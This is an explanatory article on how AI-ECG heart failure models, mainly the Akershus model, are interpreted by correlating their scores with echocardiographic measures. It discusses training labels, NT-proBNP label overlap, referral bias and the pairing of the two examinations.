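# Explaining AI electrocardiogram models by linking their scores to echocardiographic measures of heart function

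## Electrocardiogram models, echocardiography and the need for an explanation

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap, quick and painless, and doctors order one early for most patients with chest pain, palpitations or fainting. Researchers have recently trained neural networks to use ECGs to detect conditions that doctors normally diagnose by other means, such as heart failure. Such a network, called an AI-ECG model, outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, that should be higher in patients with the condition.

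The model gives a score without a reason, and echocardiography, which is ultrasound imaging of the heart, offers one way to look for one. An echocardiogram measures how far the heart's walls move, how large its chambers are and how fast blood flows between them. Many hospital patients have both examinations within a few days, so researchers can compare a model's scores with ultrasound measurements of the same hearts and see which measurements the scores vary with. *Associations between echocardiographic traits and artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography predictions of heart failure* (Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 8,147 patients at Akershus University Hospital in Norway, using a heart failure model and 15 ultrasound measures.

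### From the heartbeat to a score

Each heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. Muscle cells discharge as the impulse reaches them (depolarisation) and then recharge (repolarisation). A standard ECG shows these events in twelve "leads", each a view from a different angle. Each lead shows the beat as a series of waves. The P wave comes from depolarisation of the atria, the two upper chambers that collect blood. The taller, sharper QRS complex comes from depolarisation of the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood out. The ST segment and the T wave follow as the ventricles recharge.

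Doctors read an electrocardiogram by measuring its parts and comparing them with known limits. *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues, 2025) gives the normal time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex as 120 to 200 milliseconds, and the normal QRS duration as 120 milliseconds or less.

A neural network works from the raw signal. Stenhede and colleagues used 500 measurements a second per lead, so a ten-second, twelve-lead recording contains 60,000 numbers. Most AI-ECG models are convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the signal. A filter gives a large output wherever the trace resembles a particular shape, such as a steep upstroke. Later layers combine these outputs over longer stretches and across leads, and the last layer reduces them to one number. No one chooses the shapes by hand. During training,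 a program compares the network's output for each ECG with a label, such as heart failure or no heart failure, and adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over a large set of recordings. According to Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, this allows a network to use subtle patterns spread over several leads that conventional reading may overlook. Training also produces a very large set of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a named feature such as QRS duration.

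Stenhede and colleagues warn against reading the Akershus score as a fully calibrated probability, so a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of disease. Developers usually report how well a score ranks patients, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Akershus model had earlier reached an AUC between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the definition of the condition.

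### Why an electrical recording carries mechanical information

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, not its movement. But disease that weakens or reshapes the heart usually alters the tissue that carries the electrical impulse, which changes the waveform.

Conduction delay is the most direct case, because the electrical fault may itself cause the mechanical one. When part of the heart's conducting system fails, the impulse reaches some of the ventricular muscle late, so the QRS complex widens and the walls contract out of step. Pacing the right ventricle causes this kind of delay, and *Added Value of MAPSE to Assess LV Systolic Function*, a study of 409 patients with right ventricular pacemakers, links long-term right ventricular pacing to left ventricular dysfunction and heart failure.

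Muscle killed by a heart attack becomes scar, which neither conducts nor contracts. The loss of electrical activity can produce an abnormal Q wave, a downward deflection at the start of the QRS complex. A thick heart wall, by contrast, tends to produce taller QRS complexes. Namjouyan and colleagues state that roughly 75 to 95% of people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, have an abnormal ECG.

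The left atrium enlarges when it has to empty into a stiff ventricle for years. An enlarged atrium takes longer to depolarise, which can broaden the P wave, so the P wave holds some information about how the ventricle fills. Poor blood supply, salt imbalances and drugs can all alter repolarisation, shifting the ST segment or flattening or inverting the T wave. Conduction delay also changes the T wave, because muscle that depolarises in an abnormal order also repolarises in an abnormal order. The same ECG sign can therefore occur with different mechanical states of the heart.

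These links are too loose for most human readers to infer heart function from an ECG. *Use of artificial intelligence for detecting left ventricular dysfunction* (Węgrzyn-Witek, Przewlocka-Kosmala and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rhythm, conduction and voltage changes seen with a weak ventricle are not specific to it, and that the absence of ECG signs of thick muscle does little to rule out a filling problem. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for detecting cardiac enlargement using electrocardiograms* (Xi, 2026) describes a neural network by Zhu and colleagues that detected enlarged atria and thick or dilated ventricles with higher average sensitivity than human interpretation, and still performed well with four leads. The waveform therefore contains the information, but a network's accuracy does not show which of the changes above it relies on.

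### What an echocardiogram measures

The ultrasound measures used to study these models fall into three groups: how well the heart pumps, how it fills and at what pressure, and how it is built.

**Pumping.** Left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat:

LVEF = (volume when full − volume after contraction) ÷ volume when full

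A ventricle that holds 120 ml and ejects 70 ml has an LVEF of 58%. Global longitudinal strain (GLS) describes the same contraction by length. Software follows the speckled texture of the muscle from frame to frame and calculates how much the ventricle shortens from base to tip:

GLS = (length after contraction − length when full) ÷ length when full

Strain is negative because the muscle shortens. A wall that shortens from 100 mm to 80 mm has a strain of −20%, and one that shortens only to 88 mm has a strain of −12%. The ventricle at −20% is healthier, although −12 is the larger number. A positive correlation between a disease score and GLS, such as the one at Akershus, therefore means that the score rises as shortening gets worse. Some authors drop the minus sign and write of GLS "below 16%" to mean a weak contraction.

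Mitral annular plane systolic excursion (MAPSE) is a simpler measure of the same lengthwise movement. It is the distance, in millimetres, that the ring of the mitral valve at the base of the left ventricle travels towards the tip. *Echocardiography as a Tool to Assess Cardiac Function in Critical Care* recommends it for emergencies because less experienced examiners can measure it even when the images are poor. Tricuspid annular plane systolic excursion (TAPSE) is the equivalent for the right ventricle, which pumps blood to the lungs. The cardiac index is the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute, divided by body surface area.

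After contracting, the left ventricle untwists and relaxes. Its pressure drops below that in the left atrium, the mitral valve opens and blood rushes in. The peak speed of this early inflow is called E. Later the atrium contracts and pushes in the last of the blood, with peak speed A. *The assessment of left ventricular diastolic function* (Robinson, Ring and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the British Society of Echocardiography, states that the early phase supplies 80 to 90% of the filling in young, healthy hearts. The atrium's share grows with age.

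A third speed, e′, is that of the heart muscle rather than the blood. It measures how fast the mitral ring springs back as the ventricle relaxes, so it falls when relaxation is slow. A high E/e′ suggests a high filling pressure, because if blood enters fast although the wall recoils slowly, high pressure in the atrium is probably driving it. The ratio E/A is harder to interpret because a middling value can occur in a healthy heart or a fairly sick one. It drops when relaxation slows and the atrium has to push in more of the blood, then rises again once atrial pressure is high enough to force blood in early.

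Two more measures, left atrial volume and pulmonary artery systolic pressure (PASP), reflect the upstream effects of high pressure. According to *Evaluation of left ventricular diastolic function*, flow speeds reflect the pressure at the moment of the examination, while left atrial volume reflects its cumulative effect over time. PASP, the pressure in the vessel that leads to the lungs, rises when blood backs up behind the left heart, though lung disease can also raise it. Examiners estimate it from the speed *v* of the small backward leak that many people have at the tricuspid valve. The pressure difference across the valve, in millimetres of mercury, is about 4*v*² with *v* in metres per second, and the examiner adds an estimate of right atrial pressure. A leak at 2.8 metres per second corresponds to about 31 mmHg before that addition.

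These measures are all indirect, because measuring filling pressure directly requires a catheter in the heart. *Invasive validation of BSE-2024 vs. BSE-2013 using LVEDP and LV pre-A pressure* notes that even with a catheter, "filling pressure" can mean several different pressures, including the mean pressure in the left atrium and the pressure in the ventricle at the end of filling. *Echocardiographic assessment in arterial hypertension* advises against relying on any single ultrasound sign and describes a result as most reliable when several agree.

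To assess the heart's structure, examiners measure the thickness of the septum, the wall between the two ventricles, and of the posterior wall opposite it. They record the left ventricle's volume when full and calculate its mass from wall thickness and chamber size. To compare people of different sizes, they divide mass and volumes by body surface area, which is what "index" means in names such as left atrial volume index. Lasting change in these dimensions is called remodelling. Some hearts dilate, while others develop thick walls around a chamber of normal or reduced size.

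Limits of normal vary with the ultrasound machine, the software and the population. Li and Liu (2026) give this caution in *Multidimensional cardiac functional phenotyping beyond ejection fraction* about their values for GLS, TAPSE, E/e′ and left atrial volume, which appear in the table. The LVEF limits are American and European recommendations cited by Freire and Vaz da Silva (2026) in *Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction in Heart Failure*. The limits for e′ and the tricuspid leak come from a guideline applied in *Correlation Between Liver Stiffness and Diastolic Function*.

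| Measure | Direction that suggests disease | Common reference value |
|---|---|---|
| LVEF | Lower | Normal above 52% in men, 54% in women |
| GLS | Closer to zero | Normal about −18% to −22% |
| MAPSE | Lower | Under 8 mm goes with low LVEF |
| TAPSE | Lower | Abnormal under 17 mm |
| Cardiac index | Lower | |
| E, A and E/A | No single direction | Depends strongly on age |
| e′ | Lower | Abnormal under 7 cm/s (septal side) or 10 cm/s (lateral side) |
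| E/e′ | Higher | Abnormal above 14 |
| Left atrial volume index | Higher | Abnormal above 34 ml/m² |
| PASP | Higher | Tricuspid leak abnormal above 2.8 m/s |
| Septal and posterior wall thickness | Higher | |
| Left ventricular mass index | Higher | |
| Left ventricular end-diastolic volume index | Higher in dilated hearts; may be low in thick-walled ones | |

### Heart failure and the limits of ejection fraction

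Heart failure is a set of symptoms and signs, such as breathlessness, fatigue and swelling, that arise because the heart does not work properly. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026) estimates that 1 to 3% of adults have it and that fewer than 60% of patients are alive five years after diagnosis.

Doctors have long sorted heart failure by LVEF. Until this year the European guidelines recognised three groups: reduced (40% or lower), mildly reduced (41 to 49%) and preserved (50% or higher). In August 2026 the ESC merged the first two, reasoning that patients in the middle group have similar disease to those in the reduced group and benefit from similar treatment. Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction now means an LVEF below 50%, and heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF) an LVEF of 50% or more. An international consensus document, the Second Universal Definition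 of Heart Failure, sets no fixed boundary between the two. Its writers consider the old cut-offs arbitrary, according to Biegus and Ponikowski (2026) in *The second universal definition of heart failure (2026). What's new?* The Akershus study appeared two weeks after the new guidelines and uses the three older groups. Of its 2,007 patients with a heart failure diagnosis at any time and a recorded LVEF, 29% were in the reduced group, 27% in the mildly reduced and 44% in the preserved. A model that detected only low LVEF would miss the patients in the preserved group.

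A heart can fail while its ejection fraction stays normal, partly because LVEF is a ratio of volumes and depends as much on the size of the chamber as on the strength of the muscle. The healthy ventricle above ejects 70 ml out of 120. A thick-walled ventricle that holds only 80 ml and ejects 46 ml has practically the same LVEF, 58%, but delivers a third less blood per beat. A dilated ventricle that ejects 70 ml out of 200 has an LVEF of 35% but delivers as much blood as the healthy one. Freire and Vaz da Silva describe the small, thick-walled chamber in patients with HFpEF and the enlarged one in patients with heart failure and reduced LVEF, where dilation helps to maintain output.

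Muscle fibre direction accounts for another part. Robinson and colleagues describe a middle layer of fibres that run around the ventricle and squeeze it inwards, and a thin inner layer, under 20% of the wall, that helps to shorten it lengthwise. LVEF depends mainly on the inward squeeze, while GLS measures the lengthwise shortening. The inner layer is more vulnerable to poor blood supply and thickening of the wall, so lengthwise movement can decline while the squeeze keeps LVEF up. In *Comparative analysis of myocardial strain parameters in acute decompensated heart failure phenotypes*, 30 patients with HFpEF, or 57.7% of that group, had a GLS weaker than −16%. The group was small and acutely ill, so the percentage may not carry over to outpatients, but the result shows that contraction can be impaired even when ejection fraction is preserved.

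LVEF is also imprecise. Freire and Vaz da Silva cite a usual variability of 5 to 8% within and between observers, and a European registry in which rounding to the nearest multiple of five affected about 37% of patients. A patient whose LVEF is near 50% can therefore change category without any change in the heart.

Doctors also use a blood test to decide which breathless patients need an echocardiogram. It measures NT-proBNP, a fragment of the natriuretic peptides that heart muscle releases under increased wall stress. The level reflects the load on the muscle whatever the LVEF, and a level below 125 pg/ml makes heart failure unlikely. A raised level is harder to interpret, because NT-proBNP also increases with age, kidney disease and atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), and obesity lowers it. The normal ranges that Węgrzyn-Witek and colleagues reproduce extend to 299 pg/ml for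 women in their fifties and 743 pg/ml for women in their seventies. However, Biegus and Ponikowski note that a substantial proportion of patients with HFpEF have normal levels, even when a catheter shows clearly raised filling pressure.

### Low ejection fraction from the ECG, and what followed

The first widely influential model targeted LVEF alone. In 2019 Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic in the United States trained a convolutional network on paired ECGs and echocardiograms to identify patients with an LVEF of 35% or lower. Shaulian and colleagues report that Attia's team used more than 44,000 patients for development and more than 52,000 for testing, and reached an AUC of 0.93. The model flagged 86.3% of patients with a low LVEF (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out a low LVEF in 85.7% of the others (its specificity).

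Those figures still imply many false alarms where the condition is rare. If 3% of the people screened had a low LVEF, then in every thousand people the model would correctly flag about 26 of the 30 affected and wrongly flag about 139 of the 970 unaffected. However, patients with a positive result and a normal LVEF were about four times as likely to develop ventricular dysfunction later, according to *Revolutionizing electrocardiography*. Although the network was trained on LVEF labels, its score evidently contained information that the LVEF measured at the time did not.

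In EAGLE, a randomised trial in primary care, doctors who received AI-ECG results diagnosed more patients with low LVEF within 90 days. Shaulian and colleagues point out that it remains uncertain whether those patients lived longer or better. A European hospital cohort confirmed that such a model could work outside the institution that developed it, though less well in patients with a fast heartbeat, atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex. Kwon and colleagues trained a model to detect HFpEF and reported AUCs of about 0.87. Other groups have retrained the low-LVEF network for a stethoscope that records a single-lead ECG. American regulators have cleared several of these tools. One of them, which detects an LVEF of 40% or lower, went on sale through an additional ECG platform in June 2026. Hodson (2026), in *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*, gives the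 Medicare payment for such an assessment as about $136.

A low-LVEF model is trained on a label based on one property of the heart, whereas the developers of the Akershus model trained it on hospital diagnosis codes combined with NT-proBNP levels, without echocardiography. A score could reach a high AUC against that label by following weak contraction, stiff filling or thick walls. It could also do so by largely following older age or atrial fibrillation, both of which are common in people with heart failure. Heatmaps that mark the influential parts of the trace do not resolve this, since a highlighted QRS complex could reflect scar, conduction delay or muscle mass. A cardiologist interpreting a high score and a developer who wants to know where the model will fail both need to know which properties of the heart the score follows.

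## Finding out what the model was trained to predict

The meaning of a correlation between an AI-ECG score and an ultrasound measure depends on the label that the developers used in training. If they trained the network on ejection fraction, a correlation with ejection fraction shows only that the training worked, but if they trained it on hospital diagnoses, the same correlation gives some evidence of which form of the disease the score tracks. A reader therefore needs to know how the developers defined the label, including any cut-offs, before interpreting a correlation.

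### Labels from the echocardiogram

The Mayo Clinic's filling-pressure model was trained on labels derived entirely from ultrasound. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled ECG for left ventricular diastolic function and filling pressure*, Lee, Ito and colleagues (2024) paired ECGs with echocardiograms recorded within 14 days of each other and used four measures: e′, E/e′, the speed of the tricuspid leak and left atrial volume index. They labelled filling pressure as raised if at least three measures were abnormal, and as normal if at least three were normal. They then used the E/A ratio to split each group in two, which gave four grades, from normal filling to grade 3 diastolic dysfunction (severely impaired filling). They excluded from the training data 55,248 patients who had no clear grade because two measures were normal and two were abnormal.

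The team trained a convolutional network on 98,736 patients to output a probability for each grade and added the probabilities of grades 2 and 3 to get the probability of raised filling pressure. In 98,763 other patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.911, with a sensitivity of 83.2% and a specificity of 82.9%. According to the echocardiogram, about 22% of these patients had raised pressure, as did 58% of those the model flagged.

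Lee and colleagues also found that the ultrasound measures of filling differed clearly between the patients whom the model flagged and the rest. Because those measures defined the label, any accurate model would produce the same pattern, so it does not explain the score. It also does not show whether the pressure inside the heart was really high, since the label came from ultrasound rather than a catheter. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Dysfunction*, a 2026 review of software that reads echocardiograms, similarly warns that agreement with guideline grades is not direct evidence of accuracy in detecting raised filling pressure.

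In a more informative comparison, the Mayo team tested the hospital's earlier low-LVEF model on the same task. It detected raised filling pressure with an AUC of only 0.728 and a sensitivity of 29.3%. Both models read standard ECGs from the same hospital, so the difference in training labels most likely explains the gap. An ECG evidently contains information about filling pressure that a model trained on LVEF largely misses.

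Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *ECG-derived global longitudinal strain using artificial intelligence*, adjusted an existing ECG network to predict strain itself. They minimised the squared difference between predicted and measured GLS in 2,882 pairs of examinations from a South Korean hospital. The predictions, which they call the ECG-GLS score, correlated with measured strain at 0.64. In 1,186 patients with acute heart failure at a second hospital, the score detected a GLS of 16% or weaker with an AUC of 0.85, and one of 12% or weaker with an AUC of 0.82. Both AUCs were lower than in the training data, where they were 0.93 and 0.90.

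The ECG-GLS model was trained to predict GLS, so its correlation of 0.64 with measured GLS measures its accuracy. The Akershus score reached 0.57, although its developers used no strain measurements in training. The two correlations are only roughly comparable, because the patients differed and a wider range of illness tends to raise a correlation. The ECG-GLS score also detected an LVEF below 40% about as well as measured strain did (AUC 0.85 against 0.83). Strain and ejection fraction tend to worsen together, so the scores of a model trained on either will correlate with both.

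Later models with echocardiographic labels have similar reported accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pools five external tests of models that detect low LVEF, covering 101,875 patients, and finds a sensitivity of 0.86, a specificity of 0.79 and an AUC of 0.89. In *CardioCLIP*, Shibata, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) used one model design to predict several labels from an ECG and a chest X-ray. The AUC was highest for a raised blood level of BNP (a natriuretic peptide closely related to NT-proBNP), at 0.90, followed by 0.87 for an LVEF below 50% and 0.80 for an E/e′ above 15.

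A weak correlation with the labelled measure also needs careful interpretation. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) describes a single-lead model trained on echocardiography reports. Its predicted probability of reduced pumping function had a correlation of −0.22 with measured LVEF. The researchers call this robust, and the p-value is below 0.001, but even a weak correlation gives a small p-value in a large sample. The correlation may be weak partly because of the kind of label. Training on a yes-or-no finding does not teach a network to rank a heart with an LVEF of 65% above one with 60%, and such pairs largely determine a rank correlation when most patients have a normal LVEF.

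### Labels from diagnoses and deaths

A clinical label, such as a diagnosis code for heart failure, records what doctors concluded about a patient. A model's score can match such a label by tracking weak contraction, stiff filling or thick walls, so its correlations with ultrasound measures can show which of these it tracks.

However, clinical labels also reflect ultrasound findings. Doctors usually order an echocardiogram when they suspect heart failure, and they are more likely to diagnose it if the LVEF is low. A model trained on diagnosis codes therefore learns indirectly from echocardiograms, even if its developers never use them directly.

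An outcome label, such as death within a few years, does not specify the underlying physiology. Patients who die of a weak ventricle, lung disease or cancer all get the same label. Lee and colleagues contrast their model with one by Tsai and colleagues, who trained a network on ECG patterns associated with mortality. A strong correlation between such a model's score and filling pressure would be a discovery, but it would also be harder to interpret, because frail and elderly patients tend to have both abnormal hearts and a high risk of death from other causes.

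A model's ability to predict death does not show which kind of label it was trained on. The Mayo and ECG-GLS models both predicted death, although neither was trained on deaths. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, patients whom the Mayo model flagged for raised filling pressure died at 1.70 times the rate of the others, and the ratio for the echocardiographic label itself was 1.65. Choi and colleagues found an adjusted ratio of 1.38 for the ECG-GLS score, compared with 1.43 for measured strain.

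### How the Akershus team built its label and model

The Akershus model has a clinical label with a blood test added. Stenhede, Ravn and colleagues (2026), in *Heart failure detection in electrocardiograms using artificial intelligence and pragmatic labelling*, wanted to detect heart failure across the full range of LVEF. They started from diagnosis codes in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), but considered these too unreliable to use alone. Coding can be incomplete and can follow administrative habits, and many patients with heart failure have no diagnosis. The team therefore kept an ECG for training only if it met one of two conditions:

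- **Heart failure:** the patient received a heart failure code within 60 days after the ECG, and the highest NT-proBNP level within 30 days either side of it was above 1,000 ng/L (the same as pg/ml).
- **No heart failure:** the patient had no heart failure code at any time and no NT-proBNP measurement above 125 ng/L at any time.

These rules removed more than 60% of the 125,259 available ECGs. The remaining 47,034 came from 25,300 patients, and 10,692 of them had the heart failure label.

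In their later article on the ultrasound correlations, Stenhede and colleagues explain why they did not train the model on echocardiograms, which measure the heart directly. Doing so would have limited the training data to patients whom doctors had selected for echocardiography. It would also have tied the model to one chosen form of the disease, such as low LVEF, and so under-represented patients with HFpEF. The May paper adds that most hospitals lack large sets of paired ECGs and echocardiograms. At Akershus, only 12% of the patients in the test set had an echocardiogram within 14 days of an ECG.

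These are good reasons, but using the blood test also introduces selection bias. Patients could enter the heart failure group only if a doctor had ordered an NT-proBNP test, but they could enter the healthy group without one. The score may therefore partly reflect which patients doctors already suspected of having heart failure. The fixed limits also make younger people more likely to qualify for the healthy group. The hospital's own upper limit for women aged 75 or over is 738 ng/L, so many healthy older women who had the test would have fallen between the two groups.

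The network is an InceptionTime model, a convolutional design in which each block runs filters of several lengths side by side. It has six blocks in a row, preceded by two layers that each halve the number of samples per second. The filters are 9, 19 and 39 samples long, which in the first block cover about 70, 150 and 310 milliseconds of the recording. The shortest fits inside a normal QRS complex, and the longest spans a good part of a heartbeat. The network received eight of the twelve leads, since the four missing limb leads can be calculated from the others. It received no information about age or sex.

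Stenhede and colleagues trained five of these networks, each time holding out a different fifth of the patients to determine when the network performed best. The AI-ECG score is the average of the five outputs. The researchers also retrained two older network designs on the same label. The validation AUC was between 0.958 and 0.964 for InceptionTime and between 0.945 and 0.962 for the older designs, so the choice of network made little difference.

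### How accurate the Akershus model is

The test set contained 43,727 patients with ECGs from January 2023 to May 2025, none of whom were in the development set. The team measured accuracy against three definitions of heart failure and repeated the test on 161,352 patients from a hospital in Boston. They also trained a comparison model on diagnosis codes alone.

| Definition of heart failure used in the test | Akershus patients | AUC, Akershus | AUC, comparison model (codes only) | AUC, Boston |
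|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code within 60 days | 43,727 | 0.856 | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Code at any time, confirmed by NT-proBNP above the limit for age and sex | 34,966 | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| The strict rules used for training | 21,691 | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.957 |

Every row uses the same model, and only the patients and the definition of heart failure change. The last row leaves out half of the Akershus patients, including many borderline cases. The AUC of 0.96 therefore measures how well the score separates clear cases from people with no sign of the disease. The AUC of 0.86 covers everyone, but detecting heart failure that no doctor has coded counts as an error. Adding NT-proBNP to the training label made no significant difference under the first definition and raised the AUC by 0.01 under the strictest. The comparison model had the advantage of many more training recordings, because the codes-only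 label excluded fewer patients.

The team then checked the score against echocardiography in patients who had both examinations. They graded diastolic function with an algorithm similar to the one used at Mayo. Among patients with an LVEF above 50%, the score separated grades 2 and 3 from normal filling and grade 1 with an AUC of 0.800. The Mayo model, which was trained on these grades, reached 0.911 in a different population that included patients with low LVEF. The Akershus score thus contains a good deal of information about filling, though less than the score of a model trained to grade it.

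They also compared the AI-ECG score with the H2FPEF score, which estimates how likely a patient is to have HFpEF. H2FPEF gives three points for atrial fibrillation, two for obesity, and one each for hypertension, age over 60, a PASP above 35 mmHg and an E/e′ above 9. In 3,860 patients with an LVEF above 50%, the AI-ECG score rose steadily with the H2FPEF score. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only two of the nine points come from ultrasound, and a network that recognised only atrial fibrillation and signs of old age would probably show a similar rise. However, at every level of H2FPEF, patients with a heart failure code had higher AI-ECG scores than those without one.

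In the smallest but most telling check, the researchers started with patients who were healthy by all three definitions, with an LVEF above 50%, an NT-proBNP below 125 ng/L and no heart failure code. From this group they selected the 30 patients with the highest AI-ECG scores and the 30 with the lowest. A senior cardiologist, who did not know the scores or how the team had chosen the patients, reviewed their full records. Of the 30 patients with high scores, 24 had HFpEF or strong signs of it, compared with 3 of the 30 with low scores. A single reviewer judged only the two extremes, so the result provides little evidence about patients in between. But since all 60 had low NT-proBNP, the score must contain information beyond an estimate of the current blood level.

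### Label overlap

Those 60 patients matter because the Akershus training label already contains information about the ultrasound measures that the team later used to explain the score. This is called label overlap.

NT-proBNP rises with wall stress. For a chamber treated as a thin-walled sphere, this stress is approximately

wall stress = pressure × radius ÷ (2 × wall thickness)

High filling pressure and a dilated chamber therefore both raise wall stress, which raises NT-proBNP. *The Role of Natriuretic Peptides for the Diagnosis of Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, a 2013 review, cites catheter measurements in which BNP correlated best with wall stress and pressure at the end of filling.

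In two studies, patients with higher NT-proBNP also tended to have weaker longitudinal strain, a sign of weaker contraction. *CMR feature tracking strain patterns and their association with circulating cardiac biomarkers* reports a correlation of 0.49 between NT-proBNP and strain, measured by magnetic resonance imaging, in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. *Speckle-tracking echocardiographic strain parameters in cardiac magnetic resonance–confirmed myocarditis* reports a correlation of magnitude 0.44 in patients with myocarditis.

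A network can estimate these peptides from an ECG. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography Detects B-Type Natriuretic Peptide*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict only blood levels, not diagnoses or ultrasound measurements. The correlation between predicted and measured NT-proBNP was 0.69 in one hospital and 0.73 in another. A more recent model, described in *Identifying heart failure dynamics using multi-point electrocardiograms and deep learning*, reached a correlation of 0.77 for BNP.

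A score trained on NT-proBNP should therefore correlate with strain and filling pressure even if the network has learned nothing else about heart failure. The Akershus rules make the overlap especially strong, because everyone in the heart failure group had a level above 1,000 ng/L and no one in the other group had ever had a measurement above 125 ng/L. Among patients who had the blood test, the result alone determines the label, so a network that only estimated NT-proBNP could do well in training.

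If a score has a correlation of 0.7 with NT-proBNP, and NT-proBNP has a correlation of 0.45 with strain, multiplying the two gives a correlation of about 0.3 between the score and strain. A higher correlation, such as the 0.57 at Akershus, does not prove that the network learned more than the blood marker, because the multiplication assumes that the score and strain are connected only through the measured blood level. The effects of kidney function and body weight on NT-proBNP may leave little trace in the ECG. A network trained on NT-proBNP would then mainly learn the part of the variation that comes from the heart, and its score could follow strain more closely than the blood test does.

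Overlap may also affect which measure is most closely related to the score. De Vecchis, Baldi and Di Biase (2015), in *The Relation Between Global Longitudinal Strain and Serum Natriuretic Peptide*, studied 118 outpatients with chronic heart failure and found that NT-proBNP was more closely related to GLS than to LVEF. The same is true of the Akershus score. The 2015 study was small and covered a single clinic, but it suggests that the score's closer relationship with GLS may come from the label.

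The comparison model trained on codes alone can be used to examine this. If its correlations with strain and filling pressure were nearly as strong as the main model's, the NT-proBNP limits could not be the main source of the correlations. Some overlap would remain because doctors consult both NT-proBNP and echocardiograms before they diagnose heart failure.

### From "physiological validation" to trait characterisation

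The Akershus researchers changed how they described the ultrasound study between its two versions. The May 2026 preprint by Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues, *Associations Between Echocardiographic Traits and AI–ECG Predictions of Heart Failure*, presented the correlations as "physiological validation", said that the method gives insight into "what the model detects", and concluded that the model detects features consistent with HFpEF. It listed imperfect diagnostic labels as a limitation, but not the connection between NT-proBNP and the ultrasound measures. Its closing paragraph described the model as trained on ICD-10 labels, without mentioning the blood test.

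In the journal version of September 2026, Stenhede and colleagues call the work "echocardiographic trait characterization". They now describe the correlations as "partly expected", because NT-proBNP contributed to the label and is biologically related to ventricular function, filling pressure and remodelling. They say that the analysis is not independent physiological validation. They also narrow their claim about HFpEF, saying that the score is associated with traits relevant to the condition, which does not establish that the model identifies it. They changed "external validation" at Columbia to "external replication" of the associations that the two datasets share.

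The journal version adds several analyses, including adjustments for age, sex and other illnesses, but both versions report the same 15 main correlations. The later wording fits these correlations better, because validation would require a comparison with something independent of the label, and strain and filling pressure are not independent of NT-proBNP.

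## Pairing the two examinations and choosing the measures

A score can be correlated with ultrasound measures only in patients who had both examinations, so the rules for pairing the examinations affect the result. Stenhede and colleagues included patients admitted to Akershus between 1 January 2023 and 1 June 2025 who had an electrocardiogram and an echocardiogram within three days of each other. The 8,147 patients had a mean age of 66, and 42% were women.

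### Who is sent for echocardiography

Doctors usually order an echocardiogram only when they suspect heart disease, so the cohort is not a random sample of the hospital's patients. Of these patients, 735 (9%) had a heart failure diagnosis before the ECG, and 2,293 (28%) had one by the time the team extracted the records. About one patient in five received the diagnosis at or after the examinations, presumably often because of them.

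This selection can raise or lower a correlation. A group with many sick patients covers a wider range of heart function than the general population, which tends to strengthen the correlation. But doctors also order echocardiograms because an ECG looks abnormal, which can weaken the correlation.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. Of the 200 with an abnormal ECG, 100 have a weak heart, and of the 800 with a normal ECG, another 100 do. A weak heart is four times as common among patients with an abnormal ECG (50% against 12.5%). Doctors order an echocardiogram for everyone with an abnormal ECG, for the 100 patients with a normal ECG whose weak heart causes symptoms, and for 70 of the remaining 700. Among patients with an echocardiogram, a weak heart is less common in those with an abnormal ECG (50%) than in those with a normal one (100 of 170, or 59%), only because of which patients were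 referred.

Statisticians call this collider bias. Real referral is less clear-cut, and the main Akershus correlations run in the direction physiology predicts, so the bias did not reverse them, though it may have weakened them. The correlations apply to hospital patients whom doctors chose to examine, and may differ among the people without symptoms whom a screening programme would test.

### The time between the examinations

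A short interval between the two examinations makes it more likely that both describe the heart in the same state, but it also excludes patients. Researchers have chosen very different limits. *AI-augmented ECG for pre-echocardiography triage* uses only same-day pairs and still includes 51,055 patients, because its data come from a large specialist heart centre. The limit was 14 days for the Mayo Clinic's filling-pressure model and a year for the Columbia data that the Akershus team used for replication.

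At Akershus the two examinations could be up to three days apart, but the average gap was only 11.2 hours, and the ECG usually came first. A patient who arrives breathless and overloaded with fluid may have an ECG at once, receive drugs that remove the fluid, and have an echocardiogram the next day. Even in that time, E/e′ and pulmonary artery pressure may have fallen, while wall thickness will not have changed. A delay therefore weakens the correlations with filling pressure more than those with structure, and can change the order in which the measures rank. Stenhede and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps may have weakened their correlations, but do not distinguish between measures.

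### One pair per patient

Some patients have many ECGs and echocardiograms, and they tend to be the sickest. If researchers kept every pair, a patient with ten pairs would count ten times, and the correlation would largely reflect people with advanced disease. Ten pairs from one patient also contain less information than ten pairs from different patients, so treating them as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow.

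The Akershus team kept one pair per patient, using the ECG closest in time to the echocardiogram. This solves both problems, but it cannot show whether a patient's score changes when the heart changes.

### Possible overlap with the training data

The model's developers trained it on ECGs recorded at the same hospital between 2016 and 2022. Some of those patients will have come back after 2023, and the main text of the article on the ultrasound correlations does not state whether the team excluded them.

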